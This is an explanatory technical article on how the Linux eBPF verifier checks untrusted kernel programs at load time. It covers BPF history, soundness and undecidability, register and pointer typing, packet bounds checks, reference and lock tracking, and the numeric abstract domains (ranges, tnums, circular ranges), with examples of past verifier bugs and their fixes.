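# The Linux eBPF verifier and load-time safety checks on untrusted programs

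## What is eBPF, and why does the kernel check programs before running them?

eBPF is a part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the running system and have them execute at chosen points, such as the arrival of a network packet. The kernel is the core of the operating system: it controls memory, devices and every other program on the machine. Before it runs an eBPF program, a component named the verifier examines the program's code without executing it, and accepts or rejects it. A great deal rests on that check, because an accepted program runs inside the kernel at full speed and with almost no further supervision.

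### The trouble with running code in the kernel

An ordinary program runs in its own process. The processor's memory protection stops it from accessing other processes' memory, and if it faults, the kernel terminates it and keeps running. All kernel code, by contrast, shares one address space, so a single write through a bad pointer can damage any data structure in the system or crash the machine.

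People who run servers still want their own logic in the kernel, because packets arrive there and programs use it to request files, memory and connections. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi et al., 2024) describes the alternatives to eBPF. An operator can change the kernel's source or write a module, which is compiled code that the kernel loads on request. A bug in either can take down production machines, and someone has to adapt the code at each upgrade because the kernel's internal interfaces change between versions. Installing a modified kernel means stopping a machine's work and rebooting it, which takes weeks or months across a large fleet. An operator can also bypass the kernel and give one application direct control of the network hardware, but this gives up the sharing and isolation that an operating system provides.

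### From packet filters to eBPF

eBPF takes its name from a packet filter built for network monitors such as tcpdump. A monitor runs as an ordinary process and usually needs only a few of the packets that pass, so if the kernel copies every packet to it, most of the copying is wasted. McCanne and Jacobson (1993), in *The BSD Packet Filter*, let the monitor supply a filter that the kernel runs on each packet in place, before copying it. The kernel's developers could not foresee every filter, so each filter was written as a program for a small virtual machine, a processor that the kernel simulates in software. An earlier packet filter, completed at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in 1980, had already put such an interpreter into a Unix kernel, but its stack-based design ran slowly on the processors of the 1990s.

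The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) machine had an accumulator, an index register and a small scratch memory. Its instructions loaded bytes from the packet, did arithmetic, compared values, jumped and returned. A filter returned the number of bytes to keep, or zero to discard the packet. Selecting all Internet Protocol (IP) traffic took four instructions. One loaded the two bytes at offset 12, where an Ethernet packet carries its type, one compared them with the code for IP, and the other two returned a non-zero number for a match and zero otherwise. On a Sparcstation 2, BPF took about 5 microseconds to reject a large packet, while Sun's existing facility, which copied packets before filtering them, took 450.

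This design was easy to make safe. Jumps led only forward, so control flow formed a directed acyclic graph, no instruction could run twice, and every filter came to an end. A load beyond the end of the packet stopped the filter with a return value of zero, so the worst result was a lost packet. Division by zero also stopped the filter. These two checks ran at run time for every packet. They worked because a filter changed only its own scratch memory, so the kernel could stop it at any instruction with nothing to clean up.

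According to Starovoitov's *BPF* (2015), BPF entered Linux in 1997, with version 2.1.75. A process passed its filter to the kernel, which briefly checked the code and attached it to a socket, the endpoint of a network connection. BPF was later put to other uses. *Linux Socket Filtering aka Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a filter for seccomp, which applies the same kind of program to a process's system calls (its requests to the kernel), allowing some calls and ending the thread that makes a forbidden one.

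Alexei Starovoitov, the creator of eBPF, first proposed it in 2013. Corbet (2014) reported in *The BPF system call API, version 14* that the patches for its system call had reached their fourteenth version by September 2014, with features cut to make them manageable for reviewers. The first verifier code dates from 26 September 2014, and Linux 3.18 shipped it that December. "Extended BPF" replaced the original BPF's two 32-bit registers with ten 64-bit ones and added a read-only pointer to a 512-byte stack. Its instructions stay close to those of real processors, so that a compiler in the kernel can translate them almost one for one. Programs also gained maps, which are data structures that persist between runs and that ordinary processes can read and write, and the ability to call helpers, which are kernel functions with a fixed interface.

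With these additions, stopping a program at its first bad access was no longer enough. An eBPF program can be holding a lock or a reference to a kernel object when something goes wrong, and stopping it then would leave the kernel in a bad state. It also handles many types of pointers, and checking each one at every use would slow paths where a few nanoseconds matter. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) compares the two approaches. When a classic filter reads a packet's destination port, the kernel checks the offset each time and stops the filter if the offset is outside the packet. Since Linux 3.18, the verifier has instead checked eBPF programs once, when they are loaded.

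Sources disagree about how much eBPF owes to the older BPF. Gbadamosi and colleagues write that the classic design had no influence and that the developers kept the name only because it was familiar, while the kernel's documentation describes "similar underlying principles". Linux now converts classic filters into eBPF instructions before running them. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised the instruction set in October 2024 as RFC 9669, *BPF Instruction Set Architecture (ISA)* (Thaler, 2024), which notes that BPF no longer stands for anything. The standard defines what each instruction does but leaves the details of verification to later documents, so two systems may both conform to it and accept different programs.

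### One program from source to execution

Gbadamosi and colleagues follow a program that drops all incoming UDP traffic (UDP is one of the main Internet protocols) carried over IP version 4. It attaches to the express data path (XDP), a hook in the network driver that comes before the rest of the kernel's packet processing. In C, such a program looks roughly like this:

```c
int drop_udp(struct xdp_md *ctx)
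{
    void *data     = (void *)(long)ctx->data;
    void *data_end = (void *)(long)ctx->data_end;
    struct ethhdr *eth = data;
    struct iphdr  *ip  = data + sizeof(*eth);

    if ((void *)(ip + 1) > data_end)
        return XDP_PASS;
    if (eth->h_proto == bpf_htons(ETH_P_IP) &&
        ip->protocol == IPPROTO_UDP)
        return XDP_DROP;
    return XDP_PASS;
}
```

The kernel hands the program a context, `ctx`, from which it takes the start and the end of the packet. The first `if` tests that the packet is long enough to hold an Ethernet header of 14 bytes and an IP header of 20. The clang compiler turns the source into eBPF bytecode, which comes to about a dozen instructions:

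```
r2 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 4)      // data_end
r1 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 0)      // data
r0 = 2                     // XDP_PASS
r3 = r1
r3 += 34                   // 14 + 20 bytes
if r3 > r2 goto out        // packet too short
r2 = *(u16 *)(r1 + 12)     // Ethernet type
if r2 != 8 goto out        // not IP version 4
r1 = *(u8 *)(r1 + 23)      // IP protocol
if r1 != 17 goto out       // not UDP
r0 = 1                     // XDP_DROP
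out: exit
```

A loader, usually built on the library libbpf, reads the compiled file and submits the bytecode through the `bpf()` system call, which requires administrative rights for nearly all kinds of program. That call starts the verifier. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, it first checks the program's control flow, then simulates every instruction along all possible paths, recording what each register and stack slot may contain. In the example, the verifier can establish that the reads at offsets 12 and 23 stay inside the packet because the program reaches them only when 34 bytes are present. Without that comparison, the reads might run past the end, and the verifier would reject the program and return an error to the loader. MIT's lecture notes *Kernel extensibility via BPF* (2025) include a demonstration that comments out such a test before trying to load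 the program.

If the program passes, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates the bytecode into machine code, and the guarantee holds only if this step is also correct. In the MIT notes, compiling a seccomp filter cut the time for one run from 16 nanoseconds to 3.8. The kernel then returns a file descriptor, a number the loading process uses to refer to the program. The process makes another call to attach the program to a network device, and the driver then runs it on each packet received. Closing the descriptor for the attachment detaches the program without a reboot or any interruption to other work.

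Each program has a type that determines where it can attach and what it can do there. *BPF and security* (Edge, 2023) reports a talk by Starovoitov on the main uses. Tracing programs can read kernel data but not change it; Android uses eBPF to count network traffic by the host contacted. Networking programs can alter or drop packets. Facebook once absorbed an attack of 500 gigabits per second with an XDP program, which Starovoitov rated ten times better than earlier defences. Security programs can refuse operations, and systemd, the service manager of most Linux distributions, uses one to stop certain kinds of file system from being mounted. Newer types correct the behaviour of faulty keyboards and mice. Since Linux 6.12 (2024), eBPF programs can decide which task a processor runs next.

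### What counts as safe

Gbadamosi and colleagues divide the verifier's goal of protecting the kernel into separate properties. Memory safety means that a program never accesses memory outside the regions it is allowed to use, never uses memory after freeing it, and never treats an arbitrary number as a pointer. Every run must also terminate, because a program that loops forever inside the kernel can hang a processor. On every path to its exit, a program must release any memory it has allocated and any locks and references to kernel objects it holds. It must not put kernel addresses where ordinary processes can read them, because an attacker who learns where the kernel keeps its objects can exploit other flaws more easily. Nor may it read stack memory that it has not written, which may hold remnants of other kernel data.

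The list also covers pointer types, deadlocks and the rules of each hook. It does not cover the integrity of a program's own data. Two programs can corrupt a map value by racing to update it, and the verifier accepts this because it does not harm the kernel. The list also does not cover a program's purpose. The example above meets every safety requirement that the verifier enforces, even though it discards the replies to most domain-name lookups along with all other UDP traffic, which could cut a server off from much of the network.

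### Why the check cannot be exact

If *S* is the set of safe programs and *A* is the set an analyser accepts, the analyser is sound when *A* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every program it accepts is safe. Its precision is how much of *S* it accepts, and a safe program that it rejects is a false rejection. An analyser that rejected every program would be sound but useless. Ideally, *A* would equal *S*.

No analyser reaches that ideal for programs in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a procedure *H* could. Then one could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *p* and uses *H* to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. *D* then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* returns yes and stopping if *H* returns no. Given its own text, *D* halts exactly when *H* returns no, so *H* is wrong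 about *D*.

The result also applies to memory safety. Suppose we take any program whose memory accesses are all valid and add a write to a forbidden address after its last instruction. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original halts, so an exact test for memory safety would also decide halting. Henry Rice proved a more general result in 1953. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't.

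Strictly, these theorems apply to programs with unlimited memory. An eBPF program's ten registers and 512 bytes of stack hold 4,736 bits, so, leaving maps aside, it can be in at most 2^4736 states. An analyser could try them all in principle, but not in practice. Even a program without loops can compute any logical formula over the bits of its input and make a bad memory access only if the formula is true. An exact verifier would have to determine whether any input satisfies the formula, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case, yet verification has to finish while a user waits for the program to load.

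eBPF gets around this in two ways. The first is to restrict the language so that the questions become easier to answer. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier refused every program with a loop until Linux 5.3, and it still limits how many instructions it will explore. The small stack and the fixed list of callable functions also help. The language also removes some errors by defining a result for them. Under RFC 9669, for example, division by zero gives zero, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that a divisor is non-zero.

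The other part is to approximate, and to let every error of approximation fall on the side of rejection. The method is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values in place of the values themselves. A fragment adapted from Yu suits the purpose:

```c
char buf[8];
u64 n = val->len;          /* comes from a map: could be anything */
if (n > 8)
    return 0;              /* too long for buf */
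if (n < 1)
    return 0;              /* nothing to copy */
bpf_probe_read(buf, n, src);     /* copies n bytes into buf */
```

If the description is an interval, `n` starts between 0 and 2^64 − 1. After the first test it lies between 0 and 8, and after the second between 1 and 8. The copy therefore fits into the eight bytes of `buf`, and one pass has shown this for every possible input. For the method to be sound, each step must keep every value that could occur. If a description *a* stands for the set γ(*a*), and an instruction turns a value *x* into *f*(*x*), then the new description must cover *f*(*x*) for every *x* in γ(*a*). It may also cover other values, but this makes it less precise. For example, an interval that includes both 0 and 8 must also include 3, so if the program would misbehave only on 3, the verifier rejects it even if 3 never occurs.

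Better descriptions let the verifier accept more safe programs while remaining sound. The 2014 verifier recorded numbers only as known constants or as unknown, so it could not accept the variable length in Yu's fragment, even though the fragment is safe. Yu dates support for such lengths to Linux 4.11. eBPF programmers have continued to have safe programs rejected, and the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* acknowledges that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

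## How does the verifier check one path through a program?

### The control-flow pass

Before the verifier simulates a program, it checks the program's structure. It treats each instruction as a node in a graph, with an edge to every instruction that could run next, and searches the graph from the first instruction. According to *Notes on BPF (5)*, by the Oracle developer Alan Maguire, Linux 4.14 rejected a program at this stage if it had more than 4,096 instructions, unreachable code, a jump outside the program, or a loop. The search detects a loop when an edge leads back to an instruction it is still exploring.

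Later kernels accept larger programs and some loops, and they let a program define several functions. According to the Linux kernel's commit log, each function must end in an exit or an unconditional jump. Otherwise, execution would continue into the next function.

### Registers and their types

The second pass starts at the first instruction with a verifier state, which is a record of what each register and stack slot may hold at that point. It updates the record instruction by instruction until the path reaches an exit or breaks a rule. At a conditional jump, it follows one branch and saves a copy of the state for the other.

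eBPF has eleven 64-bit registers, according to *BPF Architecture*, the manual of Cilium, a networking project built on eBPF. R0 holds the result of a function call and, when the program ends, the program's result. R1 to R5 carry arguments, R6 to R9 keep their values across calls, and R10 is the read-only pointer to the stack. Because only five registers carry arguments, a function could take at most five until the Linux kernel update for version 7.2 (June 2026) allowed more on x86 and arm64 processors. A patch on the site of syzbot, the kernel's automatic testing service, passes the extra arguments in memory at addresses relative to a twelfth register, R11.

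To the processor, each of these registers holds 64 bits and nothing more. The verifier also gives each one a type, which exists only during verification. These are the main types:

| Type | What the register holds | What the program may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `NOT_INIT` | Nothing the program has written | Overwrite it, but not read it |
| `SCALAR_VALUE` | A number | Arithmetic, but no memory access |
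| `PTR_TO_CTX` | Address of the context | Access the fields open to this program type |
| `PTR_TO_STACK` | Address on the stack | Access memory within the stack |
| `PTR_TO_MAP_VALUE_OR_NULL` | Result of a map lookup | Compare it with null |
| `PTR_TO_MAP_VALUE` | Address of a value in a map | Access memory within the value |
| `PTR_TO_PACKET` | Address in the packet | Access bytes that a comparison has covered |
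| `PTR_TO_PACKET_END` | Address of the packet's end | Compare packet pointers with it |

When an instruction copies a register, the verifier copies its type too. Adding a number to a pointer gives a pointer of the same type at a new offset. The Linux kernel documentation describes this offset as having a fixed part, for constants, and a variable part, for numbers whose exact value the verifier cannot determine. A program cannot use the sum of two pointers as an address. The documentation describes the sum as a scalar, while Maguire lists the addition as a forbidden operation. In what the documentation calls secure mode, the verifier rejects all pointer arithmetic, because the results could reveal kernel addresses to unprivileged users.

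After a function call, the verifier gives R0 the function's return type and marks R1 to R5 as uninitialised, since the called function may have overwritten them. A program that puts 1 into R6, calls a function and then copies R6 into R0 is valid because the call preserves R6. If the program used R1 instead of R6, the verifier would reject it at the copy.

### The context and the stack

For each load or store, the verifier looks up the type of the register that supplies the address, then checks the offset, size and alignment against the rules for that type. Suppose a program loads four bytes from R6 + 8. If R6 points to the context, the verifier calls a function specific to the program type to check whether the program may read four bytes at that offset. If R6 holds the stack pointer, the verifier rejects the load because the stack extends downwards from R10, so all valid offsets are negative.

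The documentation also describes a program that begins by loading from R10 − 4. The pointer and the offset are valid, but the verifier rejects the load because the program has not yet written to that location.

Compilers often run out of registers and save ("spill") one to the stack. The verifier stores the register's whole state with the stack slot and restores it when the program loads the value again. Otherwise, a packet pointer would come back as a scalar (a plain number), and the program could no longer use it as a pointer. Changes from February 2024 extended this tracking for spilled scalars (Linux kernel, *pull-request*, 2024).

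In 2026, the Linux kernel's *Linux Socket Filter Data Structures* header still set the maximum stack size at 512 bytes, although Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi had proposed 768 in 2021. The limit traditionally applies to the combined stack use of all functions active at one time. Red Hat's *Find a durable way to tackle eBPF stack size issues* describes a network monitor that failed to load in November 2024 with the message "combined stack size of 5 calls is 544. Too large". Linux 7.2 doubled the permitted depth of nested calls from 8 functions to 16. In a patch proposing the same increase, Tsalapatis explained that task schedulers written in eBPF often exceeded the old call-depth limit while using little stack in each function. The patch kept the 512-byte stack limit.

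The stack limit differs for some programs. Starovoitov (2024) merged support for private stacks, memory set aside for eBPF outside the kernel's own stack, which gives each program in a hierarchy up to 512 bytes instead of making the whole hierarchy share 512 bytes. According to a Linux kernel commit of May 2026, the verifier may also allow a deeper stack when the user has requested the JIT compiler, but the kernel's bytecode interpreter cannot go beyond 512 bytes. The limit is lower, at 256 bytes, for programs that make tail calls from inside a called function, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2023). A tail call jumps into another eBPF program without returning. The calling function's caller still has its frame on the stack at that point, so frames can accumulate over a chain of up to 33 tail calls.

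### Map values and null checks

A program reads a map by calling a helper with a key. The helper returns the address of the matching value, or null if the map has no such key. The verifier cannot predict which, so it gives R0 the type `PTR_TO_MAP_VALUE_OR_NULL` and refuses any access through it until the program has compared it with zero:

```
call bpf_map_lookup_elem   // r0 = map value or null, id=1
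r6 = r0                    // r6 = map value or null, id=1
if r0 == 0 goto out        // below here, r0 and r6 = map value
r1 = *(u64 *)(r6 + 8)      // reads bytes 8 to 15 of the value
```

The program tests R0 for null but reads through R6, a copy. The verifier accepts this because it gives each lookup result an id that all copies share. When the test shows that one copy is not null, the verifier changes the type of every register and stack slot with that id.

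The load in the last line must also stay within the map value, whose size the map's creator fixed when creating the map. The verifier accepts the load if values are 16 bytes long but rejects it if they are 8 bytes long. If the program adds a variable index to the pointer, the verifier uses the numerical bounds it has derived for the index to check that every possible offset fits.

### References and locks

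Some helpers return an object that the program must later release. For example, a helper that looks up a network socket raises the socket's reference count, which prevents the kernel from freeing the socket while the program uses it. If the program never lowered the count, the socket would stay in memory permanently.

The verifier adds an entry for the new reference to its state and gives R0 the type `PTR_TO_SOCKET_OR_NULL`. The program then has to test for null. On the null branch it has acquired nothing, so the verifier removes the entry. On the other branch the program must pass the pointer to the matching release function. The verifier then removes the entry and marks every copy of the pointer unusable, so the program cannot release it twice or read through it later. If an entry remains when the path reaches its exit, the verifier rejects the program. Since each path has its own state,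 a single missing release in a rarely used error branch causes the verifier to reject the whole program.

The verifier tracks locks in a similar way. A map value can contain a spin lock, which makes other processors wait until its holder unlocks it. The verifier records which lock the program holds and checks that the program unlocks the same one before it exits. Two lookups in one map can return different values, so the verifier compares the values' ids as well as the maps. The kernel can also run one of the program's functions on every value in a map, and values that reached the program this way used to all have id zero. With one such function nested in another, a program could lock one value and unlock a different one. Dwivedi fixed this in September 2026 by giving each of these values its own id.

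The verifier also limits which functions a program may call while holding a spin lock. Until early 2024, a program holding a lock could not call even its own static functions, which are visible only within one source file.

eBPF programs can also allocate objects and keep them in trees or lists. A pointer read from such a structure is borrowed: the program has no duty to release it, but may rely on it only while something prevents the kernel from freeing the object. That protection can be a lock or a read-copy-update (RCU) section, a stretch of code during which the kernel postpones freeing objects that readers may be using. When the program releases the lock, the verifier invalidates the borrowed pointer, and the program can no longer read through it. When an RCU section ends, the verifier only marks the pointer as untrusted. The program may then still read through it, using loads that tolerate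 a bad address, but may not hand it to functions that expect a live object. A program can try to turn a borrowed pointer into a full reference. This may fail if the object's last owner has already released it, so the verifier demands another null check.

### Packet access, line by line

A packet's length, unlike a map value's size, is unknown until the packet arrives, so the verifier uses the program's own comparison of a pointer with the packet's end to determine which bytes are safe to access.

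The table follows the verifier through the program from the previous section that drops UDP traffic. `off` is the constant the program has added to the packet's start address, and `r` is the number of bytes from the start of the packet that a comparison has shown to exist. The right-hand column lists the registers that each line changes. At the beginning, R1 points to the context, R10 points to the stack, and the other registers are uninitialised.

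| Line | Instruction | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `r2 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 4)` | R2 = packet end |
| 1 | `r1 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 0)` | R1 = packet (off=0, r=0) |
| 2 | `r0 = 2` | R0 = 2 |
| 3 | `r3 = r1` | R3 = packet (off=0, r=0) |
| 4 | `r3 += 34` | R3 = packet (off=34, r=0) |
| 5 | `if r3 > r2 goto 11` | R1 = packet (off=0, r=34), R3 = packet (off=34, r=34) |
| 6 | `r2 = *(u16 *)(r1 + 12)` | R2 = number from 0 to 65,535 |
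| 7 | `if r2 != 8 goto 11` | R2 = 8 |
| 8 | `r1 = *(u8 *)(r1 + 23)` | R1 = number from 0 to 255 |
| 9 | `if r1 != 17 goto 11` | R1 = 17 |
| 10 | `r0 = 1` | R0 = 1 |
| 11 | `exit` | Path accepted |

Although lines 0 and 1 are written as 32-bit loads, the verifier gives their results pointer types because the rules for the XDP context define these two fields as the packet's end and start. At line 4, R3 points 34 bytes into the packet, but nothing has yet shown that the packet is that long. Line 5 checks this. If execution continues to line 6, R3 is not beyond the packet's end, so the packet has at least 34 bytes. The verifier also extends R1's range, because R1 points into the same packet. Line 6 needs the first 14 bytes and line 8 the first 24, so both pass. At the exit, R0 holds a number and the program has no references or locks to release. The three jumps to line 11 leave the verifier with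 three more paths to check, each of which reaches the exit with R0 = 2.

Without line 5, lines 3 and 4 serve no purpose but are still valid, and the verifier reaches line 6 with R1 still at (off=0, r=0). The load needs 14 bytes and the state guarantees none, so the verifier rejects the program there with the error "invalid access to packet", even if every packet on that network would have been long enough. If the program kept the comparison but tested for only 14 bytes, the verifier would accept line 6 and reject the program at line 8.

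A comparison is valid only while the packet data stays in the same place in memory. The kernel can store a packet in several pieces, and the start and end pointers cover only the first. Networking programs that run after XDP can call the helper `bpf_skb_pull_data` to bring more of the packet into the first piece, but the kernel may have to move the data to a new buffer, which could leave old pointers pointing to freed memory. After such a call, the verifier invalidates all earlier packet pointers and their ranges, and the program has to load the start and end pointers again and repeat its comparison. Maguire lists other helpers with the same effect, including those that write to the packet or change its size.

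A program's own functions can contain such calls too. The verifier checks global functions (those visible outside their source file) separately from their callers, so a Linux kernel commit by Eduard Zingerman makes it record whether each one may change packet data. Since September 2026 the verifier has also rejected programs that pass a packet pointer to a function that may change packet data. Inside the function, the verifier treats the pointer as ordinary memory and assumes it stays valid until the function returns.

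Many packet headers vary in length, so programs often add a number read from the packet to a packet pointer. The verifier gives the result an id, and pointers that differ from it only by a constant share that id. A comparison on any one of them sets the range for all of them. The number must not be negative, or the result could point before the start of the packet. Maguire got the error "math between pkt pointer and register with unbounded min value is not allowed" because of this rule. If the number could need more than 16 bits, the sum might overflow, and later comparisons set no range.

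Sharing a range is safe only if the verifier calculates the distances between the pointers correctly. In a fix of 1 October 2026, Starovoitov described a case where it did not. A program added a multiple of 8, no greater than 50, to the start of the packet to get R5, then added 8 to get R6. The verifier recorded 50 as the largest offset for R5. For R6 it calculated 58 but lowered this to 56, the largest multiple of 8 below that, so the two pointers appeared to be 6 bytes apart instead of 8. After a comparison showed only that R5 was not past the packet's end, the verifier accepted a one-byte load from R6 − 7, which is R5 + 1 and can be outside the packet. The fix stops the verifier from lowering the largest offset for such pointers.

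## How does the verifier work out what values a number can take?

The verifier keeps several descriptions of every scalar. The packet-pointer error at the end of the last section came from combining two of them, the range a number fell in and the fact that its three lowest bits were zero. The verifier's developers added the various descriptions one at a time, usually because safe programs failed to load or an unsafe one could get through, so the history of each description explains what it is for.

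### Signed and unsigned ranges

The 2014 verifier tracked a number's value only if it was a constant. Linux 4.9 (2016) added a minimum and a maximum for each scalar. The verifier narrows this range when the program compares the scalar with another value, as with the length `n` in the first section. This narrowing is called refinement.

The two bounds in Linux 4.9 did not belong together, however. An unsigned comparison treats a register's 64 bits as a number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. A signed comparison treats every pattern whose top bit is 1 as negative, so −8 and 2^64 − 8 are the same bits. Linux 4.9 kept a signed minimum and an unsigned maximum. Yu demonstrates the problem with a program in which R0 points to a map value:

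```
r1 = *(u64 *)(r10 - 16)   // unknown
r2 = -1                   // as unsigned: the largest number
if r1 > r2 goto out       // unsigned comparison
if r1 s> 1 goto out       // signed comparison
r0 += r1
*(u8 *)(r0 + 0) = 0
```

The first test never jumps, because no number exceeds the largest one, so it gives no information about R1. The verifier still set R1's minimum to 0. It set the maximum to 1 after the second test, and accepted the write because it treated R1 as either 0 or 1. But −8 passes both tests, and the program then writes to memory eight bytes before the map value. Bounds errors like this one have caused security vulnerabilities.

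In Linux 4.14 (2017), the developer Edward Cree changed the verifier to track two complete ranges for each register, one signed and one unsigned. The first test now leaves the unsigned range unchanged, the second lowers only the signed maximum, and the verifier rejects the write.

Each range can still tighten the other. If the unsigned range is [0, 8], no possible value has its top bit set, so the signed range is also [0, 8]. But a signed range of [−8, 1] doesn't narrow the unsigned range, because its values fall at both ends of the unsigned scale, and the only interval that includes both ends is the full range.

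A test on one register can also narrow the range of another. Since 2020, the verifier has recorded when two registers hold the same number, and since 2024 also when they differ by a constant. If R6 is between 0 and 8 and R9 is R6 + 8, a test that limits R6 to at most 3 lowers the maximum of R9 from 16 to 11.

### Known and unknown bits

A range describes the effect of a comparison well but often describes the effect of a bit operation poorly. Programs use a bitwise AND to clear some of a number's bits, and they rely on addresses being multiples of 4 or 8. A range cannot express that a number is even, or that it is 2 more than a multiple of 4. Linux 4.14 therefore introduced tristate numbers, or tnums, in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown (written x).

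The kernel stores a tnum as a pair of 64-bit words, (*v*, *m*). A 1 in the mask *m* marks an unknown bit, and the value *v* holds the known bits, with 0 in every unknown position, so *v* & *m* = 0. The tnum's members are all the numbers that agree with *v* wherever the mask is 0:

γ(*v*, *m*) = { *x* : *x* & ~*m* = *v* }

Here, & is bitwise AND, and ~ inverts every bit. In binary, 4 and 6 are 0100 and 0110, so the set {4, 6} gives the tnum 01x0, with *v* = 4 and *m* = 2. A tnum with *k* unknown bits has 2^*k* members.

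Addition is harder to describe bit by bit, because an unknown bit may or may not produce a carry into the next position. Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath (2026), in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*, reproduce the kernel's method, which avoids examining the bits one at a time:

```
low     = v1 + v2
high    = low + m1 + m2
unknown = m1 | m2 | (low ^ high)
result  = (low & ~unknown, unknown)
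```

The inputs are (`v1`, `m1`) and (`v2`, `m2`), and `|` is bitwise OR. `low` is the sum if every unknown bit is 0, and `high` is the sum if every unknown bit is 1. The exclusive OR (`^`) marks the positions where these two sums differ, which are the ones that uncertain carries can affect. A bit of the result is unknown if it is marked there or was already unknown in either input. For {4, 6} + 2, the inputs are (4, 2) and (2, 0):

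| Quantity | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| `low` | 0110 | 6 |
| `high` | 1000 | 8 |
| `low ^ high` | 1110 | 14 |
| `unknown` | 1110 | 14 |
| value of the result | 0000 | 0 |

The result is xxx0, which stands for all the even numbers from 0 to 14. No tnum could be more precise, because the true sums, 0110 and 1000, differ in all three upper bits. The interval gives [4, 6] + [2, 2] = [6, 8], which wrongly includes 7. A value has to satisfy both descriptions, and only 6 and 8 do.

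Edamana and colleagues proved that this addition is sound and always returns the smallest tnum that includes every possible sum. Multiplication isn't guaranteed to return the smallest tnum. The kernel uses a method much like long multiplication, going through the bits of one number and adding shifted copies of the other, and unknown bits can make the result less precise. Suppose a program multiplies 3 (binary 11) by x1, which is either 1 or 3. The unknown bit contributes either 000 or 110 to the sum. Until Linux 6.18, the kernel represented this contribution as xx0, which also allows 010 and 100, and so got xxx1 for the product.

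The algorithm that Edamana and colleagues contributed to Linux 6.18 computes both possible running totals, one with the shifted copy and one without it, and then takes their union. A bit stays known only if it is known and equal in both totals. In the example, the totals are 0011 and 1001, so their union is x0x1. That tnum has four members instead of eight, although the true products are only 3 and 9.

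Over all pairs of 8-bit tnums, the new multiplication algorithm gave the best possible result in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one. It was more precise for 95.6% of 10 million random pairs of 31-bit tnums, but for only 0.54% of 64-bit pairs, because random products of that size overflow the register. Real programs do not multiply random tnums, so none of these figures measures how many more programs the verifier accepts. But 251 compiled eBPF files from real projects did contain 8,854 multiplications, three-quarters of them 32-bit. The new algorithm was somewhat slower, taking 5.19 seconds for 10 million multiplications, compared with 4.52 seconds for the old one.

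They also used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the algorithm sound for every bit width. An earlier attempt with an automatic solver had not got beyond 8 bits. The Rocq proof extends to a C version that differs slightly from the kernel's, because the verification tool cannot handle the way the kernel passes tnums between functions.

### The lower half of a register

If a program checks that a 32-bit `int` named `len` is between 0 and 64, the compiler may produce comparisons that examine only the lower half of the 64-bit register holding it, and then pass the whole register to a helper as a length. Before Linux 5.7, the verifier tracked ranges only for the full 64 bits, so in Yu's example the comparisons did not narrow the range and the verifier rejected the call.

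In Linux 5.7 (2020), John Fastabend added a signed and an unsigned range for the lower 32 bits of each register. These ranges can bound the whole register once the verifier has determined what the upper 32 bits contain, for instance because a 32-bit instruction has set them to zero. The verifier now tracked eight bounds and the two words of the tnum for each register.

### How the descriptions exchange information

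Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe the verifier of Linux 7.1-rc1, a test version that still used this scheme. It has five abstract domains, and a register's possible values are those in all five descriptions at once:

γ(*R*) = γ_u64 ∩ γ_s64 ∩ γ_u32 ∩ γ_s32 ∩ γ_tnum

After an arithmetic instruction or a branch changes some of the descriptions, the verifier uses them to tighten one another. This step, called domain reduction, must keep every value that all the descriptions allow. A tnum's smallest member is *v* and its largest is *v* | *m* (*v* with all unknown bits set to 1), so the verifier removes any part of the unsigned range outside those limits. A range can also tighten a tnum. If the two ends of the range begin with the same bits, every number between them does too, so those bits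 of the tnum become known.

Such exchanges can miss information. Suppose a register has the range [10, 14] and the tnum 1x0x, whose members are 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both, so the most precise descriptions would be [12, 13] and 110x. But the tnum's largest member is 13, so the exchange only reduces the range to [10, 13]. The ends of that range, 1010 and 1101, share just the first bit, which is already known in the tnum. Reduction stops there, with 10 and 11 still in the range.

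An exact reduction would have to account for the gaps between a tnum's members, and Vishwanathan and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute one for these domains. Even the approximate reduction was complicated. Yu counts 327 lines of kernel code that served only to keep the eight bounds consistent, and the kernel ran the main deduction step twice in a row.

### Circular ranges

Much of that complexity came from describing the same bits with separate signed and unsigned ranges. Machine arithmetic wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest unsigned number gives 0. A comment in the kernel header by Meta (2026) compares the numbers to a clock face, with 0 at twelve o'clock and the rest in order clockwise. Unsigned ranges cut this circle at twelve, between the largest number and 0, while signed ranges cut it at six, between the largest positive number and the most negative one. If a set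 of neighbouring numbers crosses a cut, it splits into two pieces at opposite ends of the range with that cut, which must then include every number to cover both.

Linux 7.2 (2026) doesn't cut the circle. Its circular ranges, or cnums, have a base, where an arc begins, and a size, which is the number of further steps clockwise. For a register of *w* bits, the members are

{ *base* + *i* mod 2^*w* : 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *size* }

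In an April 2026 patch that used the same idea, Koike (2026) gives the example of the signed 32-bit range [−1, 3]. Its base is 2^32 − 1, the bit pattern of −1, and its size is 4. A number *v* is in the range if *v* minus the base, modulo 2^32, is at most 4. For *v* = 2 the result is 3, so 2 is in the range. For *v* = 4 the result is 5, so 4 is not. The size does not count the base because otherwise a range of all 32-bit values would have a size of 2^32, which does not fit in 32 bits.

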